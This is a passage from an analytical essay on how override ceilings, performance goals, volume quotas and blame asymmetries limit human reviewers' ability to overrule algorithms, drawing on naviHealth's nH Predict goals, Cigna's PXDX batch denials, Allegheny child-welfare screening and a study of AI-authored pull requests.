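The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to learn from overrides but also limits staff discretion. Under its rulebook, the teams that build and validate a model must determine whether overrides result from the model's weaknesses, and must report overrides to senior management and the board. A bank must not ignore an approved model's output, even when that output is commercially disappointing, and staff need approval for each override.

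### From harmful overrides to a ceiling

If overrides do harm on average and nobody can tell the good ones from the bad, the obvious remedy is to abolish them. Justifying a ceiling above zero also requires assuming that reviewers who must override less will give up their worst overrides and keep their best.

Hypothetical desks A and B both have a 10% override rate, but a 5% ceiling would affect them differently. At desk B, only 5 of the 100 overrides were right. If the ceiling made reviewers drop half of their overrides at random, wrong decisions would fall from 140 to 95, but a ban on overrides would reduce them to 50. At desk A, 82 of the 100 overrides were right, and the same random cut would raise wrong decisions from 36 to 68. A ceiling can lead to fewer wrong decisions than both a ban and unlimited overrides only if reviewers know which of their overrides are most likely to be right.

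Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel in which, under certain conditions, a firm does best to cap the number of exceptions managers can make. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treats overrides as a limited budget and applies the idea to data from a homelessness services system. Staff there overrode more at the start of the working week and less on weekends, when intake was offline, and their overrides shifted with the short-run supply of housing. The paper concludes that constrained discretion can improve welfare if organizations budget it explicitly. The timing is consistent with staff saving overrides for when they matter, but also with staff overriding when intake is open and housing is available. Timing alone can't show whether clients ended up better off.

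Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so overriding the algorithm less often brought little of the benefit that the argument predicts. Voters may push judges only toward detention, and a manager's ceiling on overrides might work differently. Still, this is a reason to doubt that results improve whenever people agree with an algorithm more.

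Of the three main studies, the one on hiring comes closest to supporting a ceiling, because it compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer. But it can't show what a frequent overrider would do if ordered to cut back. A manager with poor judgment would still use that judgment to decide which exceptions to keep and which green applicants to hire. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, but they also suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out, or tying pay more closely to performance. They warn that limits could demoralize managers and backfire with those who have valuable private information. They also expect managers' judgment to be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

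The argument also assumes that accuracy is the only purpose of review. That is nearly true for bail, because the law lets judges consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct. But a family reported to a child-welfare hotline, or a claimant about to lose a benefit, may also need a reviewer who can hear facts missing from the file and take responsibility for the decision. A ceiling on overrides might raise average accuracy and still leave them without such a reviewer. Data on profits or misconduct can't show how much accuracy is worth giving up to keep one.

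The studies justify limiting reviewers' discretion over some decisions. Based on its own evidence, the car-parts retailer could stop overrides on mature and declining products and keep them on growing ones. A hiring firm could require a second opinion before a manager takes a red applicant over a green one. Rules like these apply to kinds of cases, and an organization can test them against results and drop them if conditions change. They suit work where the outcome is clear and known fairly soon, and where the organization has checked that overrides of that kind do harm.

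These studies don't show where to set a maximum override rate for each reviewer. The hiring and bail researchers observed people who were free to override, and the retailer's experiment was about whether people could override at all. A cap would also give reviewers a reason to drop the overrides that take the most effort, regardless of merit. In the bail court, a uniform cap would have restricted the 10% of judges whose overrides made decisions more accurate and fairer. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker, and they call for research on how weaker judges can learn from the best ones and how to constrain those who can't.

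## Agreement with the algorithm as a performance goal

A manager can restrict overrides without counting them, by giving staff a goal they can meet only if they stay close to the algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, set such a goal at its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages patients' rehabilitation after they leave hospital. Ross and Herman (2023) revealed the goal in a series of articles for the health news site STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

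naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company in 2020 for $2.5 billion. By 2023 naviHealth was managing nursing home care for UnitedHealth's own plans and for competitors such as Humana. Together these plans covered more than 15 million people, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

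### From forecast to discharge date

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. A case manager enters the diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients and produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the estimate was 17 days.

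The estimate describes how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and that the software also learns from their stays. Traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days after a three-day hospital stay, so a plan that follows a 17-day estimate may stop paying long before that limit.

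Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, assemble the patient's records, run the software and talk to the nursing home and the family. As the discharge date approaches, they either press for more days or recommend that the plan stop paying. A physician medical reviewer then makes the final decision, so a case manager who asks for more days than the software forecast is proposing an override that the physician can accept or reject. Screeners and supervisors at the Allegheny hotline divide the work in much the same way.

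In 2021, case managers complained that physicians were rejecting their requests. In at least two of the cases, the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager later told the reporters that the company knew of no such complaint and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

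naviHealth also taught case managers how to defend the forecast. If a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, a training document suggested replying that the software had compared the patient with similar people across the country, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says it wrote the document to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is a fair one if the nurse's answer can change the decision.

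### The 3% and 1% goals

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers the goal of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast. For 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to the total for all of a case manager's patients, so if the software had forecast 100 days for ten patients together, they could stay 101 days between them.

The goal measures deviation from a forecast, so it is similar to an override rate, but the two can differ widely. An override rate counts each departure once, however large, while naviHealth's figure adds up days, so short stays cancel out long ones. Each of the hypothetical groups below has ten patients, and the software has forecast ten days for each patient.

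| Group | What happened | Patients kept past the forecast | Total days | 1% goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten stay 10 days | 0 | 100 | Met |
| B | Five stay 6 days and five stay 14 | 5 | 100 | Met |
| C | One returns to hospital after 2 days, one stays 18 days, eight stay 10 | 1 | 100 | Met |
| D | One stays 12 days, nine stay 10 | 1 | 102 | Missed |

Group B's case manager met the goal despite keeping half the patients past the forecast, while group D's missed the goal by keeping one patient for two extra days. In group C, one patient could stay eight extra days only because another had gone back to hospital. A case manager's room to ask for more time for one patient therefore depends on how the others on the list are doing, which has nothing to do with whether that patient needs it.

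The 2023 goal explicitly included "short stays" like the one in group C, when a patient quickly returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If the 2022 calculation left them out, the two margins aren't directly comparable, and the move from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears. When short stays are included, a case manager's figure also improves when a patient's condition worsens enough to need a hospital.

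Ross and Herman watched a case manager at work who had 27 patients, and 40 during one recent week. If the software forecast 17 days for each of the 27, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, described a patient who was prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2 that naviHealth's software forecast. Covering those 16 days would take more than three times the group's allowance. The 3% goal would have allowed almost 14 days for the group, which is also less than this one patient needed.

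Chance alone would also make many case managers miss the goal, so narrowing the margin would mostly have penalized bad luck. Suppose the forecasts are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. For 27 patients with 17-day forecasts, the average stay would typically differ from the forecast by about 1.5 days, or 9%. Under these assumptions, a case manager who made every decision correctly would have an average stay more than 1% over the forecast about 46% of the time, and more than 3% over about 37% of the time.

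Across 100,000 patients, the same variation would move the average by only about 0.15%. If a company's total stayed 1% above the forecast, the company would know that chance was not the cause, but not whether patients were staying too long or the forecasts were too short. The difference between actual and forecast stays therefore makes sense as an indicator for the whole company, but as a goal for one person with a few dozen patients it mostly reflects chance, unless that person adjusts the stays to match the forecasts.

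The case managers listed in one 2023 presentation met the 1% goal early in the year, but their figures crept above it in the summer. Some may have kept asking for extensions, or their patients may have been sicker. Appeals may also have contributed. An appeal against the end of payment typically adds several days to a patient's stay, and a supervisor told case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days in the first months of 2023. If naviHealth counted those days against the forecast, a case manager's figure got worse whenever an outside body agreed with the patient.

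### What employees described

Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the goal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Even before the 3% goal, managers had asked employees who repeatedly tried to extend stays whether they needed retraining. Case managers said that physicians refused most of their requests for more time, and that some colleagues had stopped asking. A case manager has little reason to request more time if she expects the physician to refuse and the request to count against her.

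Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former case manager in the November 2023 article who agreed to be named, recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch thought Medicare's rules did not support a longer stay, so her account shows pressure to meet the date but is not clear evidence of a wrongful denial.

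naviHealth dismissed Lynch in the spring of 2023. She said the reasons were her failure to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and missed deadlines for paperwork. The company had first put her on a performance plan. She blamed the missed deadlines on her caseload. Her account supports the claim that the length-of-stay figure could count toward a dismissal, but it can't show that the figure alone would have been enough.

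The evidence is strongest for the goal itself, which the reporters saw in internal documents for two successive years. The evidence of discipline comes from a few former employees, who may have been unhappier than those who stayed. Nobody has published how many case managers missed the goal or what happened to them. Several former employees also found the software useful. One supported the aim of getting patients home sooner, where they usually want to be and face a lower risk of infection, but acknowledged that the company had a financial interest in this.

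### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told the reporters that it was false to say naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". The company said that medical directors, who are physicians, make the decisions to stop payment by applying Medicare's coverage criteria, and that they do not rely on "a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". naviHealth's spokesperson told KFF Health News that the software's length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only" and help patients and nursing homes plan for discharge.

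A spokesperson also said that the company derived the 1% goal from company-wide data and used it as one of several measures of performance. If case managers missed the goal, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

Much of this is compatible with what the employees described. The company does not deny that the goal existed. A physician can make every final decision while a case manager, with the goal in mind, decides whether to ask for more time and what to put in the file. A goal for total days sets no limit for any particular patient, but a case manager who is over the total has to cut days from patients on the list. The company and the former employees disagree mainly about how much weight supervisors gave the figure. The company describes it as a prompt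 to investigate, while the former employees say their supervisors were preoccupied with it.

The company had a plausible reason to want shorter stays, because nursing homes had long earned more by keeping patients for as long as insurance would pay. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit that oversaw naviHealth, brought in methods for removing waste from Toyota's car factories. In a 2022 paper, he and colleagues at Optum reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care.

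The argument for limiting overrides depends on the forecasts being better than the case managers' judgment, and savings don't show that they were. The studies of hiring and bail had data on who quit or missed a hearing, so they could show that many overrides made results worse. naviHealth asked its staff to follow nH Predict more closely, but it has published no study of how well the software performs and couldn't point the reporters to any peer-reviewed test of its forecasts against patients' outcomes.

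The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told the reporters that an insurer may use software to help predict a length of stay but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. It said a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. The rule is hard to enforce by checking signatures, because a physician can sign a denial without examining the case.

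### The Lokken lawsuit

On November 14, 2023, the day the article about the 1% goal appeared, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

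The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgment and knew that the software had a "90% error rate". It also alleges that the company deliberately limited employees' discretion with the 1% goal, and disciplined and dismissed those who departed from the forecasts. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for both claims about employees, so it adds no independent evidence for them.

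UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit has no merit. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the complaint's entire paragraph about the 1% goal and discipline. That paragraph makes several claims, including one about the company's intentions, so the denial leaves unclear which of them the company disputes. As a formal response early in the case, it is less informative than the spokesperson's explanation to STAT.

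In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead and dismissed most of the others. As Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains, the surviving claims depend on the plan documents, which promised members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the court refused in September 2025.

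In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal records, including information on how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the software to replace doctors and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the court rejected the plaintiffs' demands for the source code and for all employee disciplinary records. Disciplinary records could show how often case managers were disciplined for missing the goal, and a complete set would have been the best available test of the former employees' claims.

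The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for rehabilitation and similar care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. During the same period, the company also hired many more clinical staff and standardized their training, often in favor of the cheapest type of care. The rise is consistent with pressure to follow the forecasts, but it isn't possible to tell how much of it came from the performance goals rather than the other changes.

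The case is still far from trial. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members, and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's late request to add a "filed-rate" defense, the argument that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. On September 1 the court allowed the amendment, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose changes to the other dates (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). Georgetown Law's list of the main filings includes a new answer from UnitedHealth on September 4 and another scheduling order on September 18. No court has yet ruled whether the 1% goal led to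 improper denials.

### Why reversed denials do not give an error rate

The "90% error rate" is the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth or an administrative judge reverses more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies this. Even if the figure is right, it covers only appealed denials, and the plaintiffs say that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

The plaintiffs' 0.2% figure comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organization, of plans sold in 2021 on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. The figure doesn't cover Medicare Advantage. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, has better figures for that program. The inspector general examined requests for admission to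 skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

Readers can use either set of figures to estimate how many denials might have been wrong. The table shows this estimate for 10,000 denials, on the assumption that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

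| | Plaintiffs' figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Denials overturned | 18 | 1,710 |
| Denials nobody contested | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.2% | 17% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | Almost 100% | 99% |

The appeals in the plaintiffs' figures provide almost no evidence about the other denials, but the inspector general's figures at least set a meaningful minimum for the share that were wrong. How far the true share exceeds that minimum depends on who appeals. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so uncontested denials would be correct more often. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal or have no relative who can do it for them.

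An overturned denial isn't always a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent in new records, or the insurer may have decided that the dispute wasn't worth the cost. Still, HHS OIG concludes that the extremely high rate of reversals means some people were initially refused care they needed, and that it raises concerns about the denials nobody contested. That conclusion is reasonable even if the error rate is below 90%.

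A denial rate and a forecast's error rate also have different denominators. naviHealth handled half of the requests in the inspector general's review and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials that patients appealed. Even if all its denials had been wrong, it would have wrongly denied 14% of the requests, not 90%. These decisions were also about whether to admit a patient, while the 1% goal was about how long patients stayed.

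Neither set of appeals can therefore give nH Predict's error rate (p). To measure it, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of forecasts, including those that nobody contested, and judge how long each patient needed care. The appeals over ending payment could have been a partial check, because outside contractors decide them and naviHealth already recorded how often each contractor sided with patients. Instead, Lynch said, her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why. The company said it asks patients for their reasons so that it can resolve whatever led to the appeal. A former case manager recalled a supervisor telling her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could review the case again.

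### Checking the goal against patients' outcomes

naviHealth could have tested its goal in the way that Bahrain's central bank has lenders test their overrides, by tracking the results. It could have followed the patients who stayed past the forecast and those who left on time, and compared how many fell, returned to hospital or died. An insurer receives the bills when its members go back to hospital, so much of the data would already be at hand. The performance measures in the 2023 presentation covered the length of stays, the number of patients each case manager handled and the share they spoke to in person. Frontline staff told Ross and Herman that they didn't always know what happened to patients after discharge.

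## How volume quotas limit overrides

naviHealth also tracked how many patients each case manager handled. A volume quota is a required number of cases per reviewer in a given time. It contains no rule about overrides, but it limits them whenever overriding takes longer than agreeing, as it usually does. To agree, a reviewer reads the case and clicks. To override, the same reviewer may have to find a missing document, phone someone and write out the reasons.

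### How many overrides fit in a day

Suppose a reviewer who works 480 minutes a day needs 5 minutes to agree with a recommendation and 25 minutes to override it. With a daily quota of 60 cases, agreeing with all of them would take 300 minutes and leave 180. Each override takes an extra 20 minutes, so the reviewer has time for 9 overrides, or 15% of the cases. With a quota of 80, agreeing with all of them would take 400 minutes, and the remaining 80 minutes are enough for 4 overrides, or 5%.

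For a day of T minutes, a quota of N cases, a minutes to agree and b minutes to override, the highest override rate that fits is

(T/N − a) / (b − a).

| Daily quota | Average minutes per case | Overrides that fit | Highest override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 14 | 35% |
| 60 | 8 | 9 | 15% |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| 96 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the quota by a third, from 60 to 80, cuts the room for overrides by more than half. This has the same effect as announcing a 5% ceiling on overrides, which a manager would have to defend to staff and perhaps to auditors, but a manager who raises the quota may not realize it.

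How much this limit matters depends on the software's error rate. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer with 60 cases needs to make 6 overrides and has time for 9. With 80 cases, the same reviewer needs to make 8 and has time for 4, so the catch rate can't exceed 50%. If only 3% are wrong and errors are independent of each other, more than four occur on about 9% of days, and the quota of 80 seldom prevents a needed override. But a software fault, like the one that produced false scores at the Allegheny hotline, can cause more errors at once than reviewers would have time to override.

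A 5% ceiling and a quota of 80 allow the same number of 25-minute overrides, but the ceiling counts a quick correction the same as a long dispute, while the quota limits overrides by the time they take. If an override takes 10 minutes instead of 25, the reviewer has time for 16 of them, so the quota mainly limits overrides that need some investigation. Reviewers can also get around a quota by staying late, since an extra hour allows three more 25-minute overrides.

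### Missing errors and letting them through

A reviewer who is short of time can miss errors by looking at each case less closely, or can notice an error but let it through because contesting it would take too long. The catch rate is the share of errors the reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those the reviewer contests. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors and contests all of those has a catch rate of 80%. If haste reduces both shares to 50%, the catch rate falls to 25%.

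Extra reading time helps with the first problem but not the second, because a reviewer who has read the file carefully still needs 25 minutes for the override. A reviewer can make room for 13 overrides under the quota of 80 by cutting the time for each agreement from 5 minutes to 2, but will find fewer reasons to override in 2 minutes.

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw the AI's advice after making their own first judgment overrelied on it slightly more often when hurried. The paper also cites an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to revise their first answer usually made them rely on the AI less. Hurried people may favor whichever answer is quickest, which was their own first answer in Cao's experiment but is usually the software's at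 a review desk.

The first problem is worse for reviewers of AI agents, because an agent can produce actions and text faster than anyone can check them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that mental overload leads people to take shortcuts, and they cite experienced developers who assumed code was correct because it had passed automated tests.

Lack of time can also make an algorithm's recommendations worse. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of a child-welfare agency, 16 of 20 participants said they couldn't use the agency's algorithms as intended because of constraints such as high caseloads. One assessment required them to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers to get consistent information. If caseworkers skip those interviews, the algorithm works from poorer data and its error rate may rise, while staff have less time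 to notice the errors.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had almost no time to notice errors in the denials they signed. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) system, in which an algorithm compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for a given diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match, the algorithm marks it for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can reject a claim on medical grounds.

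Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and one medical director denied 121,000 of them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At 5 minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, equivalent to roughly 78 people working full time for the two months.

Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases. ProPublica doesn't report a required number or a penalty for slow work, so the scorecards may not have amounted to a quota. Former employees said that doctors using PXDX did not see patients' records, so more time alone would not have given them anything to check the algorithm against. The time records show how little time the doctors spent, but not whether the scorecards were the reason.

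Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care, and declined to answer further questions. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said the explanation about faster payment made no sense to him, because Cigna had been paying these claims before it introduced the system.

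The override rate at Cigna is unknown. Former doctors there said that the spreadsheet counted only denials, and it isn't clear how many claims the system approved. Appeals would reveal few mistakes, since Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

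### Agreeing against one's own judgment

There is evidence from the Allegheny hotline that people let through errors they have noticed. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched eleven of them at work. Some said pressure over frequent overrides sometimes led them to agree with the screening tool against their own best judgment. One said screeners would ask whether they had to assign a high-scoring referral for investigation when the allegation itself raised no safety concern. The worker would talk it through with them because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

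Workers perceived this ceiling, and no volume quota was involved. But the time an override takes gave them a second reason to agree. Supervisors who override the high-risk protocol have to write an explanation, which workers found tedious, and the researchers concluded that staff may sometimes agree to avoid the extra work. While the researchers watched, two supervisors made 14 decisions in a combined hour and a half, or a little over 6 minutes per decision. That is close to the 6-minute average under the hypothetical quota of 80, but two people answering researchers' questions are a poor guide to the normal pace.

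Kawakami and colleagues conducted 13 interviews, too few to measure how often workers gave in to the pressure. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, supervisors were still regularly overriding the tool in 2024, so the pressure had not stopped them. But workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they no longer expected their feedback to improve it.

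A heavy workload can also increase overrides. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, analyzed 64,870 referrals at an unnamed county agency (two of the paper's authors work for Allegheny County). Staff departed from the tool's recommendations most often when the workload was high or low. They investigated more low-risk referrals than the tool recommended when there were few cases in the system, and turned away more high-risk referrals when there were many.

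The quota arithmetic doesn't predict the rise in overrides under heavy load, because it counts only the reviewer's time. A supervisor who turns away a high-risk referral has some writing to do but saves a caseworker an entire investigation. One supervisor whom Kawakami and colleagues observed screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. A heavy workload seems to favor whichever decision makes less work for the office, which for high scores is the override. Tang and colleagues regard this as a strength of human review, since the tool doesn't account for workload. They had not yet tested whether reviewers were right about the families in the extra overrides, and were still trying to rule out other explanations for the pattern.

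### A target for authors that doubled the load on reviewers

A quota can also affect reviewers when it applies to the people whose work they check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

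The goal applied to pull request authors, and the study mentions no quota for reviewers. But the company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that anyone reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

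For every 100 pull requests the company handled before the target, it later handled 310. Reviewers commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. Approvals without comment rose from 50 to about 146, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99 (calculated from the published shares). The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. If reviewers have a fixed amount of time for slow review, extra cases get fast review, as in the quota arithmetic.

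Haste isn't the only explanation for the fall in human review, since some of it was a decision by managers. The company moved much of the work to AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, and later began approving some changes automatically. Human reviewers also kept reading AI-written code. Pull requests labeled AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

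### What a flat merge rate can hide

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. An unmerged pull request isn't necessarily an override, since its author may have abandoned the change. A reviewer may also have objected to a pull request that was merged after the author fixed the problem.

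Even if the merge rate stayed the same when volume doubled, review could be either careful or careless. The example below describes a hypothetical company before its output doubles, then gives two versions of what happens afterwards.

| | Before | After, good review | After, thin review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty pull requests | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Faulty ones that reviewers block | 80 | 160 | 170 |
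| Sound ones that reviewers block | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Merge rate | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Faulty ones merged | 20 | 40 | 230 |
| Merged ones later reverted | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Thin review catches about 43% of the faults, compared with 80% for good review, but the share of faulty changes has also doubled, so reviewers block the same number. If the code had not got worse, thinner review would have raised the merge rate to about 95%. A flat merge rate is therefore evidence against careless review only if the quality of submitted code has stayed the same, and a company that has just switched to AI-written code can't assume that.

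A flat revert rate is better evidence. The thin-review column is consistent with it only if the company finds 20 of its 230 merged faults, where it used to find half. That is possible when nobody has read the code closely, but users tend to notice a broken product however the code was reviewed. He et al. make a similar argument. They also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, because reverts miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

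### Needless second-guessing and delay

A reasonable defense of quotas is that some of the time reviewers spend on overrides is wasted. Overrides can do more harm than good when the software is rarely wrong. In that case, a quota that left less time for overriding would improve decisions without anyone having to single out a reviewer or write a rule about overrides.

Slow review also harms people who are waiting. If 80 cases arrive each day and a reviewer clears 60, then after 20 working days 400 people are in the queue, and the newest will wait more than six days. In the county data, Tang and colleagues found that a 1% increase in active investigations was associated with investigations about 1.6% longer. At the software company, most pull requests bypassed close review. Among those that did get a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging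 in 2026, compared with 63 before the volume rose and about 114 at the peak.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than the few hundred dollars that former executives said it can cost to process a denial in the usual way. Without batch denials, Cigna would probably have kept paying the claims without looking at them.

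Muney's figures are a good reason not to spend 25 minutes of a doctor's time on a $135 claim, but they don't justify signing a denial without reading the file. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which requires objective and flexible review.

The claim that quotas remove needless overrides is harder to support. A quota leaves less time for long overrides, but these may be either pointless disputes or the only way to find out that a record is wrong. Cigna's records, the Allegheny interviews and the developer data have no comparison group with a lighter quota, so they can't show which overrides reviewers give up first.

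Much also depends on how the manager sets the quota. A manager might measure how long cases take in an ordinary month, when reviewers override 10% of recommendations. The average case then takes 7 minutes, and a quota of 68 cases a day is fair. If the software deteriorates and reviewers need to override 20%, the same 68 cases would take 612 minutes, more than two hours longer than the working day. Reviewers who meet the quota and go home on time can make only 7 of the 14 or so overrides needed, so the desk's override rate stays at 10%.

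## Who is blamed for overriding and for agreeing

A reviewer with plenty of time may still agree with a recommendation that looks wrong, because a mistaken override would bring more blame than a mistaken agreement. Blame here means the personal consequences of a mistake for the reviewer, such as a reprimand, a lawsuit or bad press. A blame asymmetry exists when one of these two mistakes brings more blame than the other.

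### How sure a reviewer has to be

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance q that a recommendation is wrong. Agreeing with a wrong recommendation brings blame A, and overriding a correct one brings blame O. Overriding also takes extra effort k, whether or not the override turns out to be right. The expected cost of agreeing is q·A, and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − q)·O + k. Overriding is therefore the cheaper choice when

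q·A > (1 − q)·O + k, which is the same as q > (O + k)/(A + O).

The right-hand side is the override threshold, which is how sure the reviewer must be that the system is wrong before overriding it. The units of A, O and k are arbitrary because only their ratios matter.

| Blame for wrongly agreeing (A) | Blame for wrongly overriding (O) | Extra effort (k) | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
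| 10 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 20% |

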